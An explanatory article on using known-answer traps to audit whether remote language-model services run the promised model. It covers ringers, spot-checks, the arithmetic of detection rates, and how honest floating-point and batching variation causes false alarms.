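# Known-answer traps for detecting cheating in machine-learning services, and the limits set by honest numerical variation

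## What is a known-answer trap, and what cheating is it meant to catch?

A known-answer trap is an input sent to a remote machine-learning service by someone who already knows, from a trusted copy of the same model, what the output should be. A different output is evidence that something other than the promised model produced it. The method is older than these services. Jin, Zhang and colleagues recount in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) that people who distributed computations to volunteers' computers used tasks whose answers they already knew.

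Suppose a customer pays for Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta published in 2024. It is an open-weight model, so anyone may download its weights, the 405 billion numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. But it is so large that most users have to run it through someone else's service, as Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) point out in *Model Equality Testing*. The customer sends text over the internet, gets text back and pays by the amount of text, but cannot see what happens in between. To check the service, the customer rents a large enough machine for an afternoon, loads the published weights and asks for the height in metres of an obscure hill. This copy returns 1,412 every time the customer asks. A week later the customer slips the same question in among the ordinary work for the paid service, which returns 1,250.

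The provider runs a model on its own machines and returns outputs to customers. The auditor, who may be the customer or a third party, checks those outputs. The reference is the trusted copy of the model, and the trap is the question about the hill. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) allow the auditor to run the reference or to query a provider it already trusts. The second option matters for closed models, whose developers don't release the weights. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) check resellers of closed models against the developer's official service. A customer who doubts the developer itself has no trusted service to compare against.

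The trap checks for the answer this model gives, even if that answer is wrong. If the hill is really 1,387 metres high, a better model that returned 1,387 would still fail, and should, because it is not the model the customer is paying for. Fang and colleagues deliberately keep questions to which the reference repeats the same wrong answer. Correct answers are weak evidence because so many models share them. On questions about common facts, other models matched the reference's answers between 78 and 96 percent of the time. Ordinary exam-style tests have the same weakness. When Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 70B on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, it scored 78.2 percent, and a compressed version scored 77.8.

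### What a provider might run instead

The simplest way to cheat is to serve a smaller model than the one promised. The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, for example, needs about a sixth of the memory of the 405-billion-weight version. Resellers have an even stronger incentive to cheat, because they can forward a request to any model on the market. In March 2026, Fang and colleagues recorded prices for 16 models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many providers. The prices ranged from $0.05 to $5.00 per million tokens of input (a token is a word or a piece of one). A reseller that charged the highest price but used the cheapest model would keep 99 percent of what it charged for input. Some sellers may also substitute a rival model of similar cost because it is easier to get, or because it is available in a region where the promised one is not.

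Quantization, which is subtler, stores each of the model's numbers with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks the weights of the 405-billion model from 810 gigabytes to about 203, so the provider needs far fewer chips and can often reply faster. The model keeps most of its ability, but its outputs shift slightly. Whether this counts as cheating depends on what the provider promised, which can be vague. OpenRouter's documentation page *PublicEndpointQuantization* lists the precision levels an endpoint may have, from 4-bit to 32-bit, and includes "unknown" as a permitted value. *API-TAIL* (2026), a study of how to audit services from their text alone, classes services as honest if they advertise 16-bit or 8-bit weights or state no precision, and it puts 4-bit services in a separate group. An auditor has to decide which precision to accept as correct before building a trap, since the reference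 must run at that precision.

A provider can also keep the right weights but do less work with them. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, lists the ways: skipping some of the model's layers, consulting fewer of the specialised sub-networks (experts) that some models choose between, dropping the early part of a long conversation, or cutting the amount of reasoning the model does before it answers. A short trap question will not expose a provider that truncates long conversations, because there is nothing to truncate. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, however, leave reduced reasoning out of their audit on the ground that a reseller billing by the token gains nothing from it. That seems right for per-token billing but wrong for a flat subscription, where the provider saves money on every token the model does not generate.

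Some alterations have purposes other than saving money. A provider may fine-tune the model (train it further on new data) or add a watermark, a statistical pattern that lets the provider recognise its own text later. It may also insert hidden instructions before the customer's request. Jin and colleagues include malicious alterations, where a provider or an intruder edits replies to steer the customer's decisions.

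A provider saves the most computation by not running a model at all. For repeated or similar requests, it can return a stored reply or a template, which takes almost no computation. Stored replies also make a trap ineffective when the auditor uses it a second time, because if the first reply was genuine, the stored copy will pass.

Any of these can happen on only some requests. A provider might divert traffic when its machines are busy, or might mix genuine and substituted answers precisely because the mixture is harder to catch. If P is the distribution of replies from the promised model, R the distribution from the substitute, and c the share of requests that the provider diverts at random, the customer receives replies from

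(1 − c) P + c R.

When c is 0.1, nine in ten replies come from the promised model, so that model will most likely answer any single trap. An auditor can use simple probability to calculate how many traps are needed.

### Faults and settings that look the same

On 5 August 2025, a routing fault at the AI developer Anthropic began sending some requests for its model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the fault affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16 percent in the worst hour, on 31 August. Customers sent to the wrong servers tended to stay there, so the fault could affect some customers heavily and others not at all. Customers would find it very hard to tell such a fault from deliberate substitution on a share of requests. Anthropic states that it never lowers quality because of demand or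 server load, but customers cannot check this from the replies.

Sometimes a service runs the promised model but changes how it is set up. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in its programming tool Claude Code from high to medium. That month it also introduced a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, and in April it added an instruction to keep replies short. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that together the three changes looked to users like a broad decline. Undisclosed settings are routine even when nothing has gone wrong. *API-TAIL* reports that one model developer's own service applied a sizeable presence penalty, which lowers the score of any word already used. A local copy of the model run without that penalty would give different outputs from the developer's service.

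A provider can also reroute requests openly and deliberately. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page says that when automated monitors flag a request to GPT-5.3-Codex as possible cyber misuse, the company may send it to the less capable GPT-5.2, and that the request logs show which model replied. A trap about breaking into a server could fail simply because it was rerouted this way.

A failed trap is evidence about what the machines computed, but much weaker evidence about why. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), who audited unofficial resellers in *Real Money, Fake Models*, caution that a measured difference from the official service does not identify its cause, and that even a match with some other named model does not establish what the operator intended. The cause matters a great deal to anyone about to make a public accusation, but it may not matter much to a customer. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues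 (2025), in *DiFR*, count a wrong setting or a bug as a deviation just as they count a wrong model, because in each case the customer did not get the specified computation.

### What comes back from a model

A language model produces text one token at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a selection step uses those scores to pick the next token. The model then repeats the process with the new token added to the text, so changing one token early in a reply can change everything after it.

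The margin is the gap between the highest and second-highest logits. In a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 5.0, 4.8 and 1.0, the margin is 0.2. If quantization lowers the first logit by 0.15 and raises the second by 0.1, their order reverses. With a margin of 3, the same changes would not reverse the order.

Greedy decoding, also called temperature 0, always takes the token with the highest logit. Sampling draws the next token at random, and token i, with logit ℓᵢ, has probability

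pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ / T),

where T is the temperature and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1 the three tokens in the example have probabilities of about 54, 45 and 1 percent. A lower temperature concentrates the choice on the front-runner, and a higher one spreads it out.

Greedy decoding suits a trap because a sampled reply can differ from the expected one by chance. For spot checks on open-weight models, Karvonen and colleagues recommend sending greedy requests and then replaying them on a trusted copy. Computing the expected answer afterwards is equivalent to having it beforehand. However, greedy decoding makes the check narrower. As Gao and colleagues observe, it compares only the most likely token at each step, while customers who sample depend on all the other probabilities too. Requesting greedy decoding also doesn't guarantee it. In December 2024 Anthropic found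 that its software for one type of chip occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature 0, which would have made the correct model fail a greedy trap.

Some services also return log probabilities, the natural logarithms of the pᵢ. In the example, they are −0.61 and −0.81 for the two leading tokens. At temperature 1, the difference of 0.2 equals the margin, so an auditor who sees both numbers knows how close the choice was.

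An auditor may therefore have labels, text or numerical scores to compare. Some models return only a label, such as the name of the object in a photograph, and a disturbance changes the label only if it is large enough to overcome the top label's margin over the runner-up. Text can reveal more, because a small shift might change the choice of any token. Numerical scores such as log probabilities show the shift even when the text is identical, but providers withhold them more often than the other forms. When Cai and colleagues surveyed eleven services in March 2025, four returned no log probabilities, and the others returned them for between one and twenty tokens at each position, out of vocabularies that can exceed a hundred thousand.

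### Two ways to be wrong

A false alarm occurs when an auditor accuses an honest provider, and a miss occurs when the auditor clears a cheating one. Either error is easy to avoid on its own. For example, an auditor who never accuses anyone raises no false alarms but misses every cheating provider.

Fang and colleagues treat the false-alarm rate as the more important of the two, because a wrong accusation harms an honest business. The acceptable rate depends partly on how many providers the auditor plans to test. *API-TAIL* sets a ceiling of 10 percent for each honest service. Its method stayed under 7 percent on all 26 ordinary honest services in the study, but a method with a 10 percent rate would wrongly accuse two or three of them if it tested each one once.

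An honest provider's machines do not compute exactly the same numbers as the reference, so a trap that requires an exact match will sometimes flag a provider that ran the model as promised. Allowing small differences will let some cheating through, because a lightly quantized model also differs from the original only by small amounts.

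## How does a planted known answer catch a cheat, and how many are needed?

The method grew out of computations with one right answer. Around 2000, projects such as SETI@home, which searched radio-telescope recordings for signs of extraterrestrial life, split large computations into small tasks for volunteers' home computers. Some volunteers cheated, although they could gain little more than a higher place on a public ranking. Zhao and Lo (2005), in *Result Verification and Trust-based Scheduling in Open Peer-to-Peer Cycle Sharing Systems*, report that some SETI@home volunteers faked work, while others used unauthorised patches that ran faster but gave wrong results. Belenkiy, Chase and colleagues (2008), in *Incentivizing Outsourced Computation*, mention a modified program that skipped the computation and returned bogus results.

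Planting a few tasks with known answers can expose a cheat without comparing their answers with anyone else's. It also adds less work than giving every task to at least two people and comparing their answers, which at least doubles the work and fails when the people conspire or happen to run the same faulty patch.

### Ringers

Golle and Mironov (2001), in *Uncheatable Distributed Computations*, worked out how to plant answers in a search. Suppose a supervisor has a message in both plain and encrypted form and wants the key that turns one into the other. The supervisor divides the possible keys among many workers. Each worker encrypts the plain message with every key in its portion and reports any key that produces the encrypted version. Only one portion contains the right key, so a worker who replies "not found" without trying any keys will almost always be correct. The supervisor can't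 confirm the reply without repeating that worker's search.

Before sending out a portion, the supervisor secretly picks a few keys from it at random, encrypts the message with each, and adds the results, called ringers, to the worker's list of targets. The worker must report every key that produces a listed target. Making ringers takes the supervisor very little computation, because encrypting with a known key takes one step, while getting from the result back to the key takes a search. (Mathematicians call a function with this property one-way.) The worker can't tell the ringers from the real target, since every encrypted message looks like random characters.

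If a worker searches only a share p of its portion, each of n ringers has a chance p of lying in the part it searched, so the worker finds all of them with probability pⁿ. With ten ringers, a worker that searches half its keys escapes detection about once in a thousand tries, while one that searches 90 percent escapes 35 percent of the time. Ringers are therefore much better at exposing large shortcuts than small ones. Golle and Mironov's guarantee reflects this limit, since it lets a participant prove, with high probability, only that it did most of its assigned work.

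A worker who knows how many ringers to expect can cheat by stopping early. Someone who receives five targets, for example, knows that four are ringers and can stop after finding the fourth. On average, the last of n ringers turns up after n/(n + 1) of the search, which is 80 percent for four ringers. The remaining keys are very unlikely to include the real one, and the supervisor cannot tell that the worker skipped them.

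Golle and Mironov's answer was to add bogus ringers, decoy targets that no key in the worker's portion produces. Suppose the supervisor adds ten targets and tosses a coin for each to decide whether it is genuine or bogus. A worker that has searched 80 percent of its keys and found four targets doesn't know whether the other six are decoys. Each has a one-in-six chance of being genuine, so a worker that stops here will miss at least one genuine target with probability 1 − (5/6)⁶, or about 67 percent. If the supervisor had added only the four genuine targets, the worker could have stopped after finding the fourth without risk.

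### Planting answers in other kinds of work

*Hardening Functions for Large-Scale Distributed Computations* (Szajda, Lawson and Owen, 2003) extended ringers from searches for a secret key to problems that look for the best solution, such as the shortest route through a set of cities. The supervisor doesn't know any good routes in advance, so it first gives a small share of the tasks to two workers each, compares their answers, and plants the best routes in the remaining tasks. Very few tasks have to go out twice, because a first wave covering 2 percent of the work is virtually certain to turn up at least 100 of the 10,000 best solutions. The job takes longer, however, because it runs in two waves instead of one.

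The wording of the instructions matters. If the supervisor asks for routes of specific lengths, the worker can see which routes are ringers. If the supervisor asks for the ten best routes, an honest worker may leave out a ringer because its portion contains ten better ones. Szajda and colleagues recommend asking for every route below some length, which hides the ringers but still requires the worker to report them.

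They also dealt with Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate a quantity by running many random trials. Even these can have a known answer, because a computer's random numbers usually come from a formula that starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence. The supervisor runs the simulation with one seed, hides that seed among several others, and asks the worker for a result from each. This works only if the random-number program behaves identically on every machine. Belenkiy and colleagues state more generally that a supervisor can check an answer only if the computation is deterministic, and that it must supply the seed for a randomised one. Greedy decoding serves the same purpose as a fixed seed in a trap for a language model.

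Ringers don't suit computations where each step uses the result of the previous one, such as testing whether a very large number is prime, because there is nowhere to plant an intermediate answer. Szajda and colleagues instead have several workers swap partial results and check one another. A language model also works step by step, but some replies are short enough that an auditor can plant the whole task.

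Even where planting is possible, a ringer that seems well hidden in theory can be easy to spot in practice. If the supervisor in the key search has only the encrypted message and wants any key that turns it into readable text, a ringer must also produce readable text. Finding keys that do so may take more computation than giving every task to two workers. The auditor of a language model has a milder version of this problem, because a question whose answer is easy to check may not resemble anything a customer would ask.

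### Spot-checks and quizzes

Sarmenta (2001), in *Volunteer Computing*, turned the idea into a general routine called spot-checking. At random moments, the supervisor gives a worker a task whose correct result it already has or can check afterwards. If the worker gets it wrong, the supervisor throws out everything that worker has submitted in the batch and, if possible, bars the worker from doing more. When one task in ten is a spot-check, the total work grows by only 11 percent.

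If one task in ten is a spot-check, a worker that falsifies every result has a 90 percent chance of surviving each task, and so about a 0.5 percent chance of surviving 50. A worker that falsifies one result in five survives 50 tasks about 36 percent of the time. Sarmenta calculated how often a cheat that knows the rate of checking should falsify results to do the most damage. At this rate, even that cheat gets fewer than four bad results accepted on average, however long the batch. This limit holds only if the supervisor bars cheats for good. If a cheat can leave after one bad result and return under a new name, spot-checking is practically useless.

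Sarmenta also saw a reason not to bar people too quickly, since a power fluctuation or software glitch may cause a good worker's computer to return a wrong answer. *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation* combined spot-checks with voting. Each passed check raised a worker's credibility, and more credible workers needed fewer others to confirm their results. In simulations where a fifth of the workers were saboteurs, this reduced the error rate to one in a million with about three times the original work, while voting alone would have required more than 32 times the original work.

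In Zhao and Lo's scheme, Quiz, the client mixes several quiz tasks at random with real tasks and sends the whole package to one machine. The client accepts all the results if every quiz answer is right; otherwise it discards the package and has another machine do the work. Suppose three machines in ten are dishonest and falsify half of their results. Without quizzes, 85 percent of the results the client accepts are correct. With four quizzes in each package, a dishonest machine passes one time in sixteen, and the share of correct results rises to 98.7 percent by Zhao and Lo's formula.

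A customer who sends documents to a language model overnight could use Quiz almost unchanged, by holding back the results until the traps are found to be answered correctly. Quiz suits a live conversation less well, because the customer will have read the replies, and perhaps acted on them, before the traps are checked. Zhao and Lo also simulated machines that behave well until they have earned a good reputation and then start cheating. They concluded that a client should never stop sending quizzes altogether, even to a machine with a perfect record. Customers should likewise keep testing a language-model provider that passes an audit in its first week.

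### The number of traps

Take a provider that answers a share c of requests with a substitute model, choosing them at random. When the substitute answers a trap, let d be the chance that its answer differs from the expected one. The substitute might give the expected answer anyway, so d is usually less than 1. A single trap fails only if the provider substitutes that request and the substitute's answer is wrong, which happens with probability c × d. It passes with probability 1 − cd. If the auditor sends k traps and each is an independent draw, they all pass with probability (1 − cd)ᵏ, and the chance that at least one fails is

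1 − (1 − cd)ᵏ.

This is the ideal detection probability. It is ideal because it leaves out any chance that the promised model itself fails a trap.

Suppose the provider substitutes answers to a fifth of requests and half of the substituted answers fail, so that c = 0.2, d = 0.5 and cd = 0.1. The chance of detection is 94.8 percent after 28 traps and 95.3 percent after 29. If the provider substitutes answers to one request in a hundred, cd drops to 0.005 and the auditor needs 598 traps to reach 95 percent. When cd is small, the number of traps needed for 95 percent is about 3/(cd), which gives 30 and 600 here.

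The number of traps needed for a 95 percent chance of detection varies enormously with both quantities:

| Share of requests substituted | All substituted answers fail (d = 1) | Half fail (d = 0.5) | One in ten fails (d = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (c = 1) | 1 | 5 | 29 |
| One in five (c = 0.2) | 14 | 29 | 149 |
| One in a hundred (c = 0.01) | 299 | 598 | 2,995 |

The auditor can't control c, the share of requests answered by the substitute model, but can raise d, the chance that the substitute fails a trap, by choosing better traps. For common-fact questions like those Fang and colleagues tried, d can be as low as 0.04. At that rate, an auditor would need 373 traps to catch a provider that uses the substitute for a fifth of requests. If the substitute failed half the traps it answered, the auditor would need 29.

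If all 29 traps pass, the auditor has good evidence against a cd of 0.1 or more, but little evidence against smaller values. For example, a provider that substitutes one request in a hundred, with d still at 0.5, would pass all 29 about 86 percent of the time. A 95 percent chance of detection also doesn't mean that a provider with a clean record is 95 percent likely to be honest, because that likelihood also depends on how common cheating was to begin with.

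### When cheating stops paying

An auditor may not need to catch every cheat if the prospect of getting caught makes cheating a bad bet. Golle and Stubblebine, in *Distributed Computing with Payout*, designed a scheme on this principle for paid distributed computing, covering how the supervisor assigns work, verifies it and pays for it. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) applies the same reasoning to language-model services in which the provider puts down a deposit. Let r be the payment for a query, Δ (delta) the amount the provider saves by running a cheaper model, a the chance that someone audits the query, and L the part of the deposit it loses if the audit exposes it. An honest provider earns r. A cheating one earns, on average,

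r + Δ − aL.

Cheating therefore loses money whenever the expected penalty aL is larger than the saving Δ. If a cheaper model saves a tenth of a cent per query and the auditor checks one query in a thousand, any loss L above one dollar makes cheating unprofitable.

That calculation assumes that an audit always exposes a cheat, whereas traps expose one only with the detection probability above. Suppose a provider handles a million requests, saves a tenth of a cent on each one it substitutes, and pays a single penalty of $1,500 if it fails any of 29 traps, each with d = 0.5. Substituting every request saves $1,000 but almost certainly incurs the penalty. Substituting one in a hundred saves $10, and the traps expose it only about 14 percent of the time, but the expected penalty is still about $200. The traps would therefore deter a provider that cares about money and knows they are coming, even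 though they would usually miss it at this rate of substitution. In general, each additional substituted request saves the same amount but raises the chance of detection by less than the one before, so a fixed penalty that makes full substitution unprofitable also makes every smaller share unprofitable.

Belenkiy and colleagues set a stricter condition, meant to deter cheating even when the shortcut takes no work, such as guessing or returning a stored reply. If the supervisor catches a cheat with probability p, withholds payment and imposes a fine, the fine must be at least (1 − p)/p times the payment. The fine can equal the payment if the supervisor catches half of all cheats, but it must be at least 19 times the payment if the supervisor catches only 5 percent. Honest workers may be unable or unwilling to risk that much.

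Ordinary customers of a language-model service hold no deposit from the provider and can't fine it. They can leave, demand a refund or publish what they found, but the provider's resulting loss is hard to estimate. *Pipelined Algorithms to Detect Cheating in Long-Term Grid Computations* (2009) avoids explicit payments and treats the probability of getting caught as the main deterrent. It offers practical schemes that bring that probability close to 95 percent.

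### What has to be true for the arithmetic to hold

The calculations above need an affordable reference, independent draws, traps that the provider can't recognise, and exactly one correct answer to each trap.

Quizzes for neural networks are fairly easy to produce. Zhao and Lo considered producing quizzes efficiently an open problem, because the most direct method was for the client to run one of the tasks itself, which could take hours. A language model can answer a short question in seconds. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) proposes a test based on single-token replies and limits each audit to at most a few hundred tokens of output. Quizzes again require a lot of computation if the auditor wants to test very long conversations or long stretches of reasoning.

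The assumption of independence is less secure, because a provider may keep sending the same customers to the same servers, as happened during Anthropic's routing fault. If a provider permanently gives a fifth of its customers a cheaper model, an auditor with one account has at most a 20 percent chance of noticing, whether it sends 29 traps or 29,000. Spreading the traps over many accounts and several weeks would improve its chances. Traps can also fail to be independent because their questions are too alike. A substitute model that gives the heights of hills correctly will pass most of a set of traps about hills, so 29 such questions give much less protection than the formula predicts.

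A provider that recognises the traps can escape detection entirely. *One Token Is Enough* considers a provider that recognises published audit questions and sends only those to the promised model. In that case, c is zero for the traps, so the chance of detection is also zero, even if every paying customer gets the substitute. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026), a study of how to identify the model behind a service, reports that many existing test questions are easy to spot.

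The assumption that each trap has exactly one correct answer does not hold for neural networks as providers normally run them. Call the chance that an honest answer fails a trap q. If the auditor accuses a provider after any failure, the chance of a false alarm is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ,

which grows with the number of traps just as the chance of detection does. If q is only 1 percent, 29 traps will wrongly accuse an honest provider 25 percent of the time, and 598 traps will do so 99.8 percent of the time. The auditor who wants to catch a provider substituting one request in a hundred would end up accusing nearly everybody.

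The mismatch can be much larger than 1 percent if the auditor collects the expected answers under different conditions. *Contagious Fingerprints* compared each of nine models' answers late in a long conversation with the same model's answers in a fresh one. A standard version of Gao and colleagues' statistical test, which compares samples of replies and doesn't require an exact match, rejected the honest model in 55 to 100 percent of repetitions.

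False alarms also weaken the financial incentive to be honest, because an honest provider risks the penalty too. In *TAO* (2025), a design for checking neural-network computations with deposits and random audits, honest work is worth doing only if the payment covers the cost of the computation plus the expected loss from wrongful penalties. In the example with the $1,500 penalty and 29 traps, a q of 1 percent would cost an honest provider about $380 on average, more than a third of what it could have saved by cheating on every request.

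## Why does an honest provider often fail to return the expected answer exactly?

The simplest rule for judging a trap treats any difference from the expected output as proof of cheating. Canim, Kundu and Payne (2019), in *Methods for Accountability in Machine Learning Inference Services*, proposed this rule at IBM and called it deterministic benchmarking. In their example, a reseller claims to pass its customers' inputs to a reputable classification service, which returns a probability for each possible label. The service publishes the random seeds it used to set up its model. The client has the service set up a second copy from the same seeds, and sends the same inputs to this copy and to the reseller. The client can be fairly sure that the reseller is honest if every pair of outputs is identical, and concludes that it is a fraud if any pair differs.

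Fixing the seeds removes the randomness that programmers put into a model on purpose, but it has no effect on rounding. Two computers can run the same weights on the same input, without using random numbers, and still return probabilities that differ in the last few digits. The IBM rule would work if the reseller's answers and the client's came from the same type of machine, running the same software and handling each input the same way. An auditor can rarely arrange this with a commercial service.

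### Rounding depends on the order of addition

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of significant digits and records separately where the point goes. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Both results are slightly wrong. In floating-point arithmetic, (a + b) + c can therefore differ from a + (b + c), although the two are always equal in ordinary arithmetic.

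Many language models run in BF16, a 16-bit format that gives up precision to cover a very wide range of sizes. The next number after 1 that BF16 can store is 1.0078125. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the two small numbers are added first, their sum of 0.0043 is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078125, so the total rounds up to 1.0078125. If they are added to 1 one at a time, each is less than half the gap, so the total rounds back to 1 both times. FP32, a 32-bit format with 16 more bits of precision, gives the same total in either order for these three numbers, but not for every set of numbers.

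Longer sums have more possible results. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines, includes a short program that repeatedly shuffles and adds eight numbers whose true sum is zero. Across 10,000 shuffles, it produced 102 different totals. Language models add far longer lists. For each of its thousands of outputs, a layer multiplies thousands of numbers by weights and adds the products. It then passes the rounded results to the next layer.

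### What changes the order

A kernel is a program that carries out one operation on a chip, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. One kernel might add 4,000 products in order on a single core, while another might have four cores add 1,000 products each and then combine the subtotals. Both are legitimate, and which is faster depends on the chip and the size of the job. Software libraries therefore contain many kernels for the same operation and choose between them automatically.

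Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme measured how much these choices matter for image classifiers (*Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, 2023). They ran the same trained models on the same images on 75 platforms, which differed in processor, number of cores and memory. A single model and image produced up to 26 different lists of probabilities, the kind of output that the IBM rule compares. The label with the highest probability rarely changed.

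Differences between ordinary processors have been traced mainly to how many numbers a chip can handle in one instruction. A chip that adds 16 numbers at a time groups a sum differently from one that adds eight. The number of cores also matters, because with many cores each core's share of the work is too small for the widest instructions. Nine processor families gave five distinct outputs when each had two cores, but only three when each had 16 or more.

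Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large models, were less predictable. Just before processing the first image, the software in the study timed several algorithms once each and kept the fastest, so unrelated activity on the machine could change which one it chose. In 33 runs of the same classifier on the same image, one Nvidia P100 GPU used six sequences of algorithms and produced four distinct outputs.

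Newer GPUs have the same problem. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran the same automatic search for the fastest kernel settings on Nvidia's A100, L40S and H100 GPUs. The search produced the same settings on all three GPUs for only three of nine typical matrix multiplications. Repeating it on a single GPU changed the settings for one of the nine. The GPUs' specialised matrix units also use undocumented internal arithmetic that differs between generations, so results can round differently even when numbers are added in the same order. Cai and colleagues saw log probabilities shift within the first 20 tokens of a reply when they changed the GPU or the software that ran the model.

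A single server might also change its answer from one minute to the next, which the causes above don't explain. The kernels that generate text in language models normally add results in a fixed order, so Thinking Machines rejects the popular explanation that answers change because a GPU's cores finish in an unpredictable order and add their results as they finish. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one GPU gave identical results.

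A server processes requests from several customers together in a batch, and the number of requests in a batch varies. A large batch has enough separate sums to keep every core busy, so each core can do whole sums by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum among several cores and add the subtotals. A customer's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is, even though no text passes from one customer's request to another's. The server would give the same outputs again if it received exactly the same set of requests, but an auditor controls only one of them.

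An auditor who tests only the reference can easily miss this. The customer who asked about the hill got 1,412 every time because the rented machine processed the same request alone and in the same way each time. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, twice on a set of texts, one text at a time. The model's highest-scoring next token was the same in both runs at all 32,640 positions. When they processed the texts in batches of 32, it changed at 62 positions.

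In the same experiments, batch size sometimes had no effect. For texts of 512 tokens, none of the batch sizes tested changed the margins. For texts of 384 tokens, batches of 8 or 16 changed the margin at about 54 percent of positions, while batches of 32 changed none. An auditor who tested only 512-token inputs would wrongly conclude that batch size makes no difference.

A provider that spreads a model over several GPUs has to combine subtotals from all of them, so the number of GPUs also affects the rounding. So does the way the software divides up a request, since a server may read a long prompt all at once or in pieces, and may store and reuse results for earlier tokens. An auditor can check a finished reply by feeding the whole text to the reference in one pass, which Karvonen and colleagues put at three to five times the speed of generating it token by token. This shortcut groups the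 sums differently than the provider's server did when generating the reply.

### Experts and number formats

Mixture-of-experts models can turn a tiny rounding difference into a much larger one. In each layer, a component called a router scores the experts and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. If two experts are nearly tied for the last spot, rounding can swap them, and different weights then process the token.

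*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) compared software for training a model with software for running it, and found that about 10 percent of the routers chose different experts. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two programs running a 24-layer model chose the same experts in every layer for only 8 percent of tokens. The differences between the two programs' logits had a standard deviation of 0.24 where every layer agreed and 0.46 where at least seven layers disagreed. The different expert choices may not account for all of this increase, because larger rounding differences also make the programs more likely to choose different experts. Two commercial services that use similar serving software may well disagree less than a training program and a serving program.

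Some mixture-of-experts models limit how many tokens each expert processes in a batch, so other customers' requests in the same batch can change which experts process a given token. This changes the computation itself as well as the rounding, even though the provider is running the promised model as designed.

The number format determines how large the rounding differences are. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared BF16 with FP16, which is also a 16-bit format but has three more bits of precision. The smallest shift they observed in the margin was exactly eight times larger in BF16, as expected from the three-bit difference. On one GPU, changing the batch size changed the preferred token at 320 of 32,640 positions in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32.

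Changing the number format is a borderline case of honest variation. Du and Khan (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran six models in BF16 and FP16 on identical hardware and got different text for 49 to 100 percent of prompts. A provider that promises only "16-bit weights" could use either format and keep its promise, but an auditor whose reference used the other format would see many failed traps.

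### How one rounding difference changes a text

A rounding difference changes a token under greedy decoding only if it is large enough to overcome the margin between the two highest-scoring tokens. Yuan and colleagues show a case where this happened. On one set-up, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent, a margin of 0.125 in logits. On another set-up, "have" led by 46.65 percent to 46.64, so greedy decoding chose "have" instead of "know".

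A change of that size happens easily in BF16. Between 16 and 32, the format can store only multiples of 0.125, so a one-step change in a logit in that range is enough to erase such a margin. Cooper and colleagues found that the median margin was also 0.125 at the first token where two GPUs disagreed.

Most tokens have margins too large for numerical variation to change them. In the three models that Cooper and colleagues tested, the median margin was between 4 and 19, and only about 1 percent of positions had a margin below 0.1. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty observed 62 changes, all among the roughly 4 percent of positions with a margin below 0.05, and none at the other 31,235 positions.

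Long replies are more likely than short ones to differ from the expected answer, and Yuan and colleagues suggest that this is because small errors accumulate as the model writes. Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) tested this in *MarginGate* by comparing the stored internal state of a model running in a batch with that of a deterministic reference. The difference stayed flat while both wrote the same tokens, but when a token changed, it jumped by a factor of between 12 and 82, depending on the model and the part of the stored state measured. This suggests that long replies diverge because they contain more near-ties between the top candidate tokens, and that a late token is no less reliable than an early one with the same margin.

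Once a token changes, the two copies are continuing different texts. Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times, using greedy decoding and generating 1,000 tokens each time. The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are true. The replies continued to diverge, and by the end there were 80 distinct texts, the most common appearing 78 times.

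An auditor who used that most common text as the expected answer would have failed this honest server 92 percent of the time. Comparing only the first 100 tokens would have avoided all of these failures.

### How often honest copies disagree

Cooper and colleagues measured disagreement between GPUs while holding everything else as constant as they could. They gave four sets of maths and science questions to three open models with 3 to 8 billion weights, using the same software, greedy decoding and batches of 32. The three GPU types did not all produce the same text for 31 to 100 percent of the questions, depending on the model and question set, with a median of about 85 percent. On a single type of GPU, changing only which requests shared a batch altered 0 to 25 percent of the texts.

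These changes can affect the model's final answer as well as its wording. Yuan and colleagues ran four models on 12 honest set-ups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. One 7-billion-weight model, trained to reason at length before it answers, was especially unstable on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, and the length of its replies to the same problem typically varied by about 9,000 tokens. An auditor who compares only final answers would therefore still see honest providers fail on hard problems.

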